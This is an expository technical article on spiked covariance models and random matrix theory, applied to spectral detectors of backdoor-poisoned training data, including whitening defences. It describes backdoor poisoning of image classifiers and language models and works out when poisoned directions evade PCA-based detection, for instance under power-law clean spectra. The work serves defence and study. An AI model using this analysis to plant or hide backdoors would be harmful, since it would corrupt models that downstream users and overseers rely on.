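# Spiked covariance models with unequal clean variances, and poison detectors that whiten the data

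## Poisoned examples and the covariance of their representations

A spiked covariance model describes high-dimensional data in which the variance in a few directions differs clearly from the variance in the rest. The model matters for machine-learning security because tampering with a training set can produce this pattern: a small group of planted examples, all altered in the same way, adds a direction of variance to the data. Some detectors search for that direction. In the textbook version of the model, all other directions have the same variance, which makes the added one easier to find. In data from real neural networks, the variances are much less equal, and ordinary directions can have more variance than the planted one. A detector that checks only the direction of greatest variance then checks the wrong one. The usual solution is to whiten the data before searching, which means rescaling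 it so that ordinary examples vary equally in every direction.

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that carry a trigger, such as a few altered pixels, and labels them with a chosen class, called the target label. The trained model then assigns the target label to any input that carries the trigger but behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so a standard accuracy test does not reveal the attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first such attack to BadNets in 2017, which used a small patch on images. In clean-label versions, the attacker cannot change labels and usually needs more poisoned examples.

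A small number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry found that 250 planted images can be enough to make a network misclassify over 90% of triggered test images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a language model output gibberish when triggered. They needed about 250 documents whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, and in the largest model those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Backdoors can also survive later training on clean data. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), reported an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic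 in which backdoors from pretraining text that was 0.1% poisoned survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and larger models were more susceptible.

These detectors were first developed for image classifiers, where the poisoned examples all have the same label. They work on representations, the vectors of activations that a trained network produces for each example at a chosen layer. Tran and colleagues found that the signal was too weak for their method in raw pixels but strong enough in the later layers. They sensibly suggest that training pushes the network to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone determines the label.

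### The covariance of a clean and poisoned mixture

A covariance matrix Σ describes how a set of vectors varies. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates. The variance of the data along a vector u of length one is u'Σu, where the prime turns a column into a row. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest, the eigenvectors are the principal components, and the first is the direction in which the data vary most.

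Now take all the training examples with the target label. Let a fraction ε of them, the poison share, be poisoned. The clean representations have mean μ and covariance Σ; the poisoned ones have mean μ + Δ and covariance Σp. Δ is the mean shift. The mean of everything together is μ + εΔ, so the clean group is centred at −εΔ from the overall mean and the poisoned group at (1−ε)Δ from it. A group's spread around a point other than its own mean is its covariance plus the outer product of the offset with itself. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives

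(1−ε)(Σ + ε²ΔΔ') + ε(Σp + (1−ε)²ΔΔ').

The coefficient of ΔΔ' is ε²(1−ε) + ε(1−ε)², which simplifies to ε(1−ε). The covariance of the mixture is therefore

(1−ε)Σ + εΣp + ε(1−ε)ΔΔ'.

If the poisoned representations have the same covariance as the clean ones (Σp = Σ), the covariance of the combined data is Σ + ε(1−ε)ΔΔ'. The poison then adds ε(1−ε)(u'Δ)² to the variance along a unit vector u. This increase is largest when u points along Δ and zero when u is perpendicular to it. Doubling the mean shift Δ quadruples the added variance, and halving a small poison share ε roughly halves it.

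The assumption that Σp = Σ is convenient but probably not exactly true. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which still uses this style of detection, describes poisoned representations as more aligned with one another than with clean ones of the same class. This matters little when ε is small, because the error in the formula is only ε(Σp − Σ). An attacker who splits the poison among several triggers causes a bigger problem, because the poisoned group is then itself a mixture, so Σp has its own between-group terms and the added variance spreads over several directions. The identity also describes the whole population. In a finite sample, the variance added along a direction must exceed a threshold before that direction can be detected.

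### The PCA defence

Tran and colleagues turned the identity into a detector. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a whitening defence of the same name, calls their detector the PCA defence, after principal component analysis. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the representations of each class and subtracts their mean. The defender then finds the top principal component v and scores every example by its squared projection on v. The highest-scoring examples are removed, 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned examples, and a new network is trained from scratch on the rest.

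The method worked well in the original experiments. When Tran and colleagues labelled triggered planes as birds, the largest singular value of the centred bird representations (a measure of spread along the top component) rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The contrast was sharper with cars labelled as cats, where the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second from 892 to 1,031. One extra direction of variance should produce roughly this pattern. In 14 of the 16 runs in their main table, the removal step left ten or fewer poisoned images, and retraining brought the attack's success rate to within about one percentage point of a clean network's. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to make the clean data more varied.

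Clean and poisoned examples are spectrally separable if there is a cutoff t such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the overall mean along the top component v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie closer than t. The clean projections onto v centre on −ε(v'Δ) and the poisoned ones on (1−ε)(v'Δ), so the gap between the two centres is v'Δ, the part of the mean shift that lies along v. If v is perpendicular to Δ, this gap is zero. If the two groups also have the same continuous distribution apart from their means, their projections have identical distributions. The fractions beyond t and within t then add up to one, so they cannot both be below ε when ε is less than a half, and no cutoff works even if the groups are far apart in another direction.

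So the defence needs a guarantee that v points roughly along Δ, which Tran and colleagues prove. They show that if σ² is an upper bound on the variance of both groups in every direction, and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, the groups are separable. Because v is the top component, the variance along v is at least the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². By the mixture identity, the variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1−ε)(v'Δ)². Together, these bounds imply that (v'Δ)² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖². Separability then follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean.

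The condition is hard to meet because σ² must be at least the clean variance in the most variable direction, even if that direction has nothing to do with the poison. At a poison share of 5%, the mean shift must be about 11 standard deviations of the clean data in that direction. If the variance there is 100 times the variance along Δ, the required shift is about 110 standard deviations along Δ. The proof doesn't try to tighten the constants, and the defence can succeed without meeting them, but the dependence on the largest clean variance is real.

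Statisticians knew about the underlying problem long before data poisoning attacks on neural networks. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily account for more of the distance between two groups. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) re-creates one of Chang's examples, a 15-dimensional one, with 300 simulated points. The first two components show no grouping, and seeing the groups requires the first and the last.

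Hayase and colleagues found the same problem with backdoors. They altered one pixel in pictures of trucks, labelled them as deer, and applied the PCA defence. With 500 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the defence had removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. They explain that the clean variance is much smaller along the separating direction than along the top component, and that this is common in real data. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with the defence against 250 poisoned images, using other triggers and classes. The most likely explanation is that Δ differs in length and direction from one attack to the next, and that the PCA defence depends on a favourable Δ.

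One response is to check more components. Work on models of computer code has done this for years, and *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) repeats the reasoning that the backdoor signal may not concentrate along a single direction. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. At 1% poisoning, attacks still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average after a defence with fewer than ten components, and 10.8% of the time with ten or more. At 5% and 10% poisoning, fewer components did slightly better, though neither choice did well, and no setting was best everywhere. The mixture identity would suggest the 1% result, because less poison adds less variance and the poisoned direction therefore ranks lower. But a defender rarely knows the poison share in advance, and each extra component also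 lets in more ordinary variation.

### Whitening

Whitening multiplies centred data by a matrix W chosen to make their covariance the identity matrix, WΣW' = I. The whitened data have no correlations and have variance one in every direction, so no direction ranks above another. Infinitely many matrices do this, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (2015), but they differ only by a final rotation or reflection. PCA whitening, probably the most widely used version, rotates the data onto the principal components of Σ and then rescales each component to variance one. Hayase and colleagues use the symmetric version, the inverse square root Σ^(−1/2), which keeps the eigenvectors of Σ and replaces each eigenvalue λ with 1/√λ. The choice makes no difference to a detector, because a final rotation turns the data and their principal components together and leaves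 every projection the same length. Standardising, the more familiar operation, divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. It leaves correlations in place, so a cloud of points stretched along a diagonal stays stretched.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the clean representations are Gaussian, with variance 100 horizontally, variance 1 vertically and no correlation. Of the 5,000 examples under the target label, 250 are poisoned, so ε is 0.05 and ε(1−ε) is 0.0475. The poisoned representations have the same covariance, but their mean is 6 units higher, so Δ = (0, 6).

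| | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 100 | 1 | horizontal |
| Mixture | 100 | 1 + 0.0475 × 36 = 2.71 | horizontal |
| Mixture after whitening by Σ | 1 | 2.71 | vertical |

Before whitening, the poison nearly triples the vertical variance, but the horizontal variance is still larger. The PCA defence therefore scores examples by their horizontal position, where poisoned examples look like clean ones. Of the 375 examples it removes, about 19 are poisoned, as expected from removing examples at random. Δ would have to be about 46 units long before the vertical variance became the larger of the two.

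Whitening by Σ divides horizontal positions by 10 and leaves vertical positions unchanged, so the top component is now vertical. Along this component, the clean group's mean is 0.3 below the overall mean and the poisoned group's is 5.7 above it, and both groups have standard deviation 1. The cutoff that removes 375 examples is about 2.3 units from the overall mean, and a poisoned example has less than one chance in a thousand of falling within that distance. A typical run removes all 250 poisoned examples and about 125 clean ones.

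In that calculation, the defender whitened by the clean covariance. Whitening by the covariance of the mixture would have shrunk the vertical axis by a factor of √2.71 and made both variances equal to one, leaving no top component to find. Brubaker and Vempala (2008) address this problem in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*. Their standard hard case is a pair of parallel pancakes, two groups that are wide in every direction except the thin one that separates them. They whiten by the mixture covariance, then give points far from the centre less weight, and show that either the new mean or the new top component reveals the separating direction. A poison detector that whitens and then ranks directions by variance instead needs to estimate the clean covariance from data that already contain the poison.

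### Two meanings of heavy-tailed

Writers use "heavy-tailed" for two different departures from the textbook model, and whitening deals with only one of them.

"Heavy-tailed" sometimes describes eigenvalues that fall slowly with rank, often roughly as a power law, so that a few directions have enormous variance and a great many have a little. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) uses the word this way and notes that many datasets, including CIFAR-10, have such spectra. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) collects similar findings for vision models and for the visual cortex of mice, where the eigenvalue at rank k is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the top direction has about 100 times the variance of the hundredth. Even plain Gaussian data, with no strange individual examples, can have a power-law spectrum.

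"Heavy-tailed" can also describe the examples, meaning that some take values far more extreme than a Gaussian would produce. This can happen even when the spectrum is flat, for instance when every coordinate has variance one but occasionally jumps to twenty. The two meanings are easy to confuse because extreme entries can give the sample covariance a heavy-tailed spectrum. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) lists them as one of several causes of such a spectrum. Hayase and colleagues mean extreme examples when they warn that clean data may be heavy-tailed in some low-variance directions, and that this can distort an estimate of the clean covariance.

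A power-law spectrum makes the PCA defence use the wrong direction. Whitening by the true clean covariance fixes this, but extreme clean examples remain extreme. A clean image twenty standard deviations from the mean along some direction is still twenty standard deviations out after whitening, and a detector that scores distance along that direction will remove it before the poison.

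## When an added variance direction shows in the sample eigenvalues

A defender has only a sample from the population that the mixture covariance describes. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance, the average of xx' over the centred examples, can be far from those of the mixture covariance. How far depends mainly on the aspect ratio γ, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 5,000 examples, the two sets of eigenvalues nearly agree in ten dimensions but can differ a lot in the hundreds of dimensions common for network representations.

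*PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) gives two simulated examples. In one, all 100 population eigenvalues equal 1, yet the sample eigenvalues spread over an order of magnitude. In the other, the population eigenvalues are evenly spaced between 5 and 25, and the sample eigenvalues range from below 1 to above 50. The top sample eigenvalue is the sample's largest variance along any direction, and with so many directions, some will have much more variance in the sample than in the population. For the same reason, the smallest sample eigenvalues are too low.

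A poisoned direction has to stand out from both chance variation and the real variation in clean data. Random matrix theory gives exact answers in the limit where the numbers of dimensions and examples both grow and their ratio tends to γ.

### Equal clean variances

Suppose that clean representations have variance 1 in every direction, so Σ is the identity matrix. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the sample eigenvalues then fill the interval from (1−√γ)² to (1+√γ)², called the bulk, where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 500 dimensions and 5,000 examples, γ is 0.1 and the bulk runs from about 0.47 to 1.73. With as many dimensions as examples, it runs from 0 to 4. If there are more dimensions than examples, a fraction 1−1/γ of the sample eigenvalues are zero and the rest fill the interval given by the same formula. If the clean variance is σ² instead of 1,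 both edges are multiplied by σ².

In many real datasets, a few sample eigenvalues lie well above the bulk. Iain Johnstone proposed the spiked model in 2001 as a possible explanation: a few population eigenvalues, the spikes, differ from 1, and all the others equal 1. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, worked out where the corresponding sample eigenvalues go. If a spike ℓ is greater than 1+√γ, its sample eigenvalue tends to

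ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ−1),

which is above the bulk. If ℓ is between 1 and 1+√γ, its sample eigenvalue tends to the upper edge (1+√γ)², which is where the largest eigenvalue would have been without any spike. When γ is below 1, a spike smaller than 1−√γ also produces a sample eigenvalue outside the bulk, below the lower edge. Poison adds variance, so the upper threshold is the relevant one here.

The limits are quite accurate at ordinary sample sizes and dimensions. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 Gaussian examples in 1,000 dimensions with spikes of 3 and 4, for which the formula gives 3.75 and 4.67. The two largest sample eigenvalues were 3.78 and 4.59. With only 200 examples in 100 dimensions, and coordinates that took only the values −1 and 1, the two largest were 3.62 and 4.71.

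The formula always gives a sample eigenvalue above the true variance ℓ. The excess, γℓ/(ℓ−1), shrinks toward γ as the spike grows, so even a very strong spike looks slightly stronger than it is. The threshold for ℓ lies inside the bulk of sample eigenvalues. At γ = 0.1, many directions with a true variance of 1 produce sample eigenvalues greater than 1.4, but a direction with a true variance of 1.4 produces one of 1.75, just above the bulk's upper edge at 1.73.

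### Where the threshold comes from

Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, collect a proof that also explains the threshold. Choose coordinates so that the first axis is the spike direction and all the other axes are noise with variance 1. Suppose that the sample covariance has an eigenvalue λ outside the bulk. Eliminating the noise coordinates from the eigenvalue equation leaves a single equation in λ. The spike coordinate is independent of the noise coordinates, so the random terms in this equation average out as the sample grows, and it becomes

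∫ dF(x)/(λ−x) = 1/ℓ.

Here F is the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix. Each entry of the matrix is the inner product of two of the n examples, computed from the noise coordinates alone and divided by n. Apart from zeros, the eigenvalues of this matrix are the bulk eigenvalues.

As λ increases from the upper edge of the bulk, the left side falls steadily from 1/(1+√γ) towards zero. A solution above the bulk therefore exists only if 1/ℓ is less than 1/(1+√γ), that is, if ℓ is greater than 1+√γ. Solving for λ gives Baik and Silverstein's formula.

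The poisoned class fits this argument well when the clean variances are equal. If the poisoned representations also have identity covariance, the covariance of the mixture is I + ε(1−ε)ΔΔ', which has one spike:

ℓ = 1 + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖².

The proof requires the spike coordinate to be independent of the noise coordinates and to have a finite fourth moment, but the spike coordinate need not be Gaussian. If both groups are Gaussian, the mixture meets these conditions because the coordinate along Δ follows a mixture of two normal distributions and the perpendicular coordinates are independent standard normals.

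The poison therefore shows in the top sample eigenvalue when ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² is greater than √γ. With 500 dimensions, 5,000 examples and a poison share of 5%, the mean shift must exceed about 2.6 standard deviations. The separability guarantee of Tran and colleagues requires about 11 at the same poison share, but it is much stronger because it covers removing the poisoned examples. From an eigenvalue just outside the bulk, the defender can infer that a direction with extra variance exists, but the corresponding eigenvector may still point mostly in other directions.

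### How well the top eigenvector points at the poison

Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, studied the eigenvectors. Let u be the unit vector along the spike direction and v the corresponding sample eigenvector. The squared overlap (v'u)² is 1 if they point the same way, up to sign, and 0 if they are perpendicular. Above the threshold it tends to

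(1 − γ/(ℓ−1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ−1)),

and at or below the threshold it tends to 0. So the eigenvector does not jump into place when the eigenvalue leaves the bulk. Its overlap starts at zero and rises as the spike grows.

The table applies these formulas to the same setting: γ = 0.1, a poison share of 5%, and clean variance 1 in every direction.

| Length of mean shift Δ | Spike ℓ | Limit of top sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap with Δ |
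|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.73 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| 4.6 | 2 | 2.20 | 0.82 |
| 6.5 | 3 | 3.15 | 0.93 |
| 9.2 | 5 | 5.13 | 0.97 |

The PCA defence relies on the gap v'Δ, which is the length of Δ times the square root of the squared overlap between Δ and the top component v. For a shift of 3.2 standard deviations, v is at 45 degrees to Δ, and the gap is about 2.3 standard deviations. For a shift of 2.5, the gap is almost zero, and the defence removes examples according to noise.

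Below the threshold, the top sample eigenvalue doesn't reveal the spike either. Johnstone and Paul explain that its random fluctuations follow the same limiting distribution, the Tracy–Widom law, with or without the spike. Some tests that use all the eigenvalues do better. Li, Han and Yao (2019), in *Asymptotic joint distribution of extreme eigenvalues and trace*, point out that tests of whether a covariance is a multiple of the identity keep some power below the threshold. But these tests detect only that some direction has extra variance, and a defender must identify that direction to remove the poison.

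Paul assumed Gaussian data and a ratio of dimensions to examples that tends to a positive constant γ as the number of examples, n, grows. All but a finite number of the population eigenvalues are 1, the rest are larger, and the overlap result applies to a spike that differs from every other eigenvalue. Johnstone and Yang list further conditions in Paul's work: γ is below 1, the spike coordinates are independent, and the ratio approaches γ faster than 1/√n. They credit Lee and colleagues (2010) with extending the overlap formula to non-Gaussian data. Baik and Silverstein needed only a finite fourth moment for their eigenvalue limits and allowed any positive γ.

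Both papers cover covariance matrices other than the identity, but only those with an identity base and a number of spikes that stays fixed as the dimension grows. Of 500 directions, for example, three or four might have unusual variances, but the rest must all have the same variance. Clean representations with hundreds of different variances do not fit this model, and multiplying the data by a constant does not make them fit.

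### Unequal clean variances

Using the equal-variance model on data that do not fit it can produce many false alarms. Choi and Marron (2018), in *Estimation of the number of spikes using a generalized spike population model*, studied RNA sequencing data, which measure gene activity. For one gene they had 522 samples in 1,985 dimensions. After they removed the few largest eigenvalues, the rest still had a long right tail that looked nothing like the Marchenko–Pastur law. Most existing methods for counting spikes assume equal variances, and on such data they found hundreds of spikes or classified every component as one. A poison detector that flagged any eigenvalue above (1+√γ)² would probably have the same problem with network representations.

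Choi and Marron used a more general theory. In *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008), Bai and Yao allowed the ordinary directions to have any set of variances. They published the result with improved proofs in 2012 as *On sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*. They describe the ordinary variances by the base spectrum H, the limiting distribution of the population eigenvalues that are not spikes. A spike is a population eigenvalue outside the support of H, which is roughly the set of values that the ordinary eigenvalues take. It can lie above all the ordinary eigenvalues, in a gap between them, or below them all.

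Their result depends on one function,

ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + γℓ ∫ t/(ℓ−t) dH(t).

The function ψ comes from the same elimination argument as before. With unequal variances, an eigenvalue λ outside the bulk still satisfies ∫ dF(x)/(λ−x) = 1/ℓ, but F now depends on H. Solving for λ gives ψ(ℓ).

With actual clean eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and n examples, the formula is easier to read:

ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + (1/n) Σ ℓλⱼ/(ℓ−λⱼ).

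Each clean direction with less variance than the spike raises the spike's sample eigenvalue, and each one with more variance lowers it. The directions with variance closest to the spike's have the largest effect.

Whether the spike shows at all depends on the slope of ψ,

ψ'(ℓ) = 1 − γ ∫ t²/(ℓ−t)² dH(t).

Bai and Yao call a spike distant if the slope is positive, which means the term after the minus sign is below 1. The sample eigenvalue of a distant spike tends to ψ(ℓ), which lies outside the bulk. They call a spike close if the slope is zero or negative, and its sample eigenvalue does not separate from the bulk.

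A spike with variance ℓ is distant if the sum of (λⱼ/(ℓ−λⱼ))² over all clean directions, where λⱼ is the variance of direction j, is less than the number of examples. A clean direction with half the spike's variance adds 1 to this sum. One with 90% of it adds 81, so a few hundred directions with nearly the spike's variance can keep a spike from being distant even when there are thousands of examples. Directions with much less variance than the spike add almost nothing, and directions with much more add slightly more than 1 each.

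The equal-variance theory is the special case in which H puts all its weight at 1. Then ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ−1), with slope 1 − γ/(ℓ−1)². The slope is positive when ℓ is more than √γ away from 1. For a spike above 1, this means ℓ > 1 + √γ, which is Baik and Silverstein's threshold. At ℓ = 1 + √γ, ψ equals (1+√γ)², the upper edge of the bulk.

### Finding the bulk and the rank of a spike

ψ also determines the edges of the bulk. By a lemma of Silverstein and Choi, a positive number λ lies outside the bulk exactly when λ = ψ(α) for some α outside the support of H where ψ has positive slope. To find the bulk, one can plot ψ outside the support of H and mark the intervals where it rises. The values ψ takes on those intervals are the gaps in the sample spectrum, and the bulk is everything else.

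Bai and Yao also needed to know which sample eigenvalue belongs to which spike. For this they used a 1999 theorem of Bai and Silverstein on exact separation. Take a gap in the limiting sample spectrum, and the corresponding gap in the population spectrum. When the sample is large enough, no sample eigenvalue falls inside the gap, and the number of sample eigenvalues above it equals the number of population eigenvalues above the corresponding population gap. (The theorem has an exception for the gap next to zero when there are more dimensions than examples.)

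Bounds from above and below show that the sample eigenvalue of a distant spike ℓ converges to ψ(ℓ). Suppose exactly 400 population eigenvalues are larger than ℓ. Because ψ has positive slope at ℓ, it also increases on a short interval just above ℓ, so its values there form a gap in the limiting sample spectrum. By exact separation, 400 sample eigenvalues lie above that gap and the 401st lies below it. The interval can start arbitrarily close to ℓ, so in the limit the 401st sample eigenvalue is at most ψ(ℓ). The same argument just below ℓ shows that it is at least ψ(ℓ). A spike that ranks 401st in the population therefore produces the 401st sample eigenvalue, and a detector that checks only the largest will miss it.

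If ψ rises somewhere in the gap of the base spectrum that contains a close spike ℓ, the spike's sample eigenvalue tends to the nearest edge of the bulk. This always applies to a close spike above all the clean eigenvalues, because ψ rises once ℓ is large enough. If ψ rises nowhere in the gap, the gap has closed in the sample, and the eigenvalue tends to a point inside the bulk. That point is the bulk's quantile at the level given by the share of clean eigenvalues below ℓ. A close spike can become distant if the defender collects more data, since ψ'(ℓ) tends to 1 as γ tends to zero.

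Johnstone and Yang write Paul's overlap formula as ℓψ'(ℓ)/ψ(ℓ), using the equal-variance ψ. The elimination argument gives the same expression for any base spectrum, as long as the spike coordinate is independent of the others. So when the slope ψ'(ℓ) is only slightly above zero, the sample eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to the spike direction, even though its eigenvalue is outside the bulk.

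### An example with three clean variances

Bai and Yao work through a case in which a third of the ordinary directions have variance 1, a third have variance 4 and a third have variance 10, with γ = 0.3. The formula becomes

ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + 0.1ℓ [1/(ℓ−1) + 4/(ℓ−4) + 10/(ℓ−10)].

For positive ℓ, this function rises below 0.63, between 1.40 and 2.57, and above 13.19. The bulk therefore has two parts, from 0.32 to 1.37 and from 1.67 to 18.00. The largest clean variance is 10, but chance variation produces sample eigenvalues of up to 18. The gap between the clean variances 1 and 4 shrinks to between 1.37 and 1.67 in the sample eigenvalues, and the gap between 4 and 10 disappears.

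Bai and Yao place spikes at 15, 6, 2 and 0.5. The table adds a spike at 12 and gives the overlap for a single spike of each size.

| Spike ℓ | Slope ψ'(ℓ) | Limit of its sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.59 | 18.65, above the bulk | 0.47 |
| 12 | −1.53 | 18.00, the top edge of the bulk | 0 |
| 6 | −0.03 | inside the upper part of the bulk | 0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.55, in the gap | 0.44 |
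| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29, below the bulk | 0.62 |

(In both versions of the paper, the table has a minus sign for the slope at 0.5. This is a misprint, since the text correctly treats 0.5 as distant.)

The spike at 12 has 20% more variance than any clean direction, so with unlimited data it would be the top principal component. At this sample size it does not show in the sample eigenvalues, because about 200 clean directions have variance 10, which is too close to 12. The slope of ψ is negative at 12, so the formula does not apply there, and ψ(12) = 18.71 does not predict an eigenvalue above the bulk. The defender would need about two and a half times as many examples for this spike to show. The spike at 6 does not show either, but about 3% more examples would be enough.

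The spike at 15 shows, but its squared overlap is only 0.47. With equal clean variances of 10 and the same γ, the threshold would be about 15.5, so a spike of 15 would not show. The lower variances in the example make detection easier because they add little to the sum.

The spike at 2 is easy to see on a plot because its sample eigenvalue lies alone in the gap, but about two thirds of the sample eigenvalues are larger. Bai and Yao simulated the example with 609 dimensions and two directions of variance 2, and their sample eigenvalues ranked 406th and 407th from the largest.

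The numbers translate directly into poison. Suppose that the poison share is 5% and that Δ lies along one of the directions with clean variance 1. The mixture then has variance 1 + 0.0475‖Δ‖² in that direction. What the defender sees depends on the length of Δ:

| Length of Δ | Variance along Δ in the mixture | Effect on the sample eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| below 2.9 | below 1.40 | none outside the bulk |
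| 2.9 to 5.7 | 1.40 to 2.57 | one eigenvalue in the gap, far from the top |
| 5.7 to 16.0 | 2.57 to 13.19 | none outside the bulk |
| above 16.0 | above 13.19 | one eigenvalue above the bulk |

A stronger attack can therefore be harder to see than a weaker one. A shift of 5 standard deviations leaves an isolated eigenvalue in the gap, but a shift of 6 leaves none. The PCA defence can't use that isolated eigenvalue, since it needs a shift of more than 16 standard deviations. If Δ had pointed along a direction with clean variance 10, a shift of about 2.6 of that direction's standard deviations would have been enough. A defender could search for isolated eigenvalues in the gaps of the clean spectrum, but a power-law spectrum generally has no gaps.

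If Δ does not lie along an eigenvector of Σ, adding ε(1−ε)ΔΔ' to the clean covariance generally raises several eigenvalues a little instead of one a lot. None of them can rise past the next larger clean eigenvalue, so at most one eigenvalue of the mixture can exceed the largest clean one.

These thresholds are limits, and real samples fluctuate around them. Li and colleagues proved that, for distant spikes above all the ordinary eigenvalues, the sample eigenvalues are approximately normal around ψ(ℓ). For Gaussian data, the standard deviation is about ℓ√(2ψ'(ℓ)/n). With 609 dimensions and an aspect ratio of 0.3, n is about 2,030, and the standard deviation for a single spike at 15 is 0.36. The spike's expected sample eigenvalue, 18.65, is less than two standard deviations above the edge at 18.00, so in some samples the defender could easily mistake it for the end of the bulk.

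### Assumptions and later extensions

Bai and Yao assume that each example is a square root of the covariance matrix times a vector of independent, identically distributed entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. The aspect ratio must tend to a positive constant, and the population spectrum must tend to H. The largest population eigenvalue must stay bounded as the dimension grows, and the ordinary eigenvalues must all approach the support of H, so that none of them is itself a spike. The covariance matrix must be block-diagonal, with the spikes in one block and the ordinary eigenvalues in the other.

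For Gaussian data, assuming the block-diagonal form loses no generality, because one can rotate the data until the covariance is diagonal, and uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent. For other data, the assumption is restrictive. Jiang and Bai (2018), in *Generalized Four Moment Theorem and an Application to CLT for Spiked Eigenvalues*, point out that it amounts to generating the spiked and ordinary parts from independent variables, which they consider unrealistic for large modern datasets. Network activations very likely violate this independence.

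Jiang and Bai proved the same limits for distant and close spikes without the block-diagonal form. They also allow spikes that grow without bound, and show that the sample eigenvalue divided by its predicted value tends to 1. They require τ⁴ times the probability of an entry larger than τ to tend to zero as τ grows. This is slightly weaker than requiring a finite fourth moment, but it still excludes data in which very extreme values are common. They recommend using the actual ratio of dimensions to examples and the actual population spectrum in ψ, since both may approach their limits slowly. This gives the version of ψ with a sum over clean eigenvalues, which suits a defender who has one dataset of fixed size.

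Other papers extend the theory in directions that could matter for representations:

- *The Asymptotic Properties of the Extreme Eigenvectors* (2024) covers the sample eigenvectors of spikes over a general base, including some cases without a finite fourth moment.
- *Inference for Spiked Eigenstructure under Generalized Covariance and Correlation Models* (2024) proves parallel results for correlation matrices. A defender who standardises each coordinate before looking for outliers needs these, with H taken from the correlation matrix.
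- *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (2026) deals with far more dimensions than examples, as in a wide network with few examples per class.
- *Features Extraction Across Multi-Source Heterogeneous Data* (2026) treats Bai and Yao's outliers as standard theory and credits Ding and Yang (2021) with a general version for separable covariance models, in which the examples as well as the coordinates may have unequal variances.

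Jiang and Bai still require the ordinary eigenvalues to stay bounded. A power-law spectrum violates this condition if its smallest eigenvalues stay fixed as the dimension grows.

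## How power-law clean spectra hide the poisoned direction

In a power-law spectrum, many natural directions have more variance than a typical poisoned one. The smaller variances are also very close together, so estimates from a finite sample mix neighbouring directions. How much either effect helps an attacker depends on how steeply the variances fall.

### What researchers have measured

To measure the spectrum, researchers usually pass many inputs through a network, compute the covariance of the activations at one layer, and plot the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank. If the points lie near a straight line, the spectrum is roughly a power law, and the line's downward slope is the exponent a.

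The idea came from neuroscience. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice viewing 2,800 natural images. The spectrum of the responses followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, fitted over ranks 11 to 500. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the power law in the responses persisted when the researchers whitened the images.

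Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, looked for the same pattern in three families of image networks. Most middle layers had exponents below 1 in convolutional networks and above 1 in vision transformers. The deepest layers of all the networks had exponents near 1, which matters because detectors usually use the later layers. Their covariance formula does not subtract the mean, so a large mean activation can show up as an extra top eigenvalue.

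Language models give similar results. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) fitted components 10 to 50 of the activations in GPT-2 XL and found a decay no steeper than 1/j at any depth. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-2 and Pythia models, using the last layer's activations at the final token of 15,000 sequences of web text. They also found power laws, but the exponent kept changing. After a short collapse at the start of pretraining, the exponent fell as the representations spread over more directions, and later rose again.

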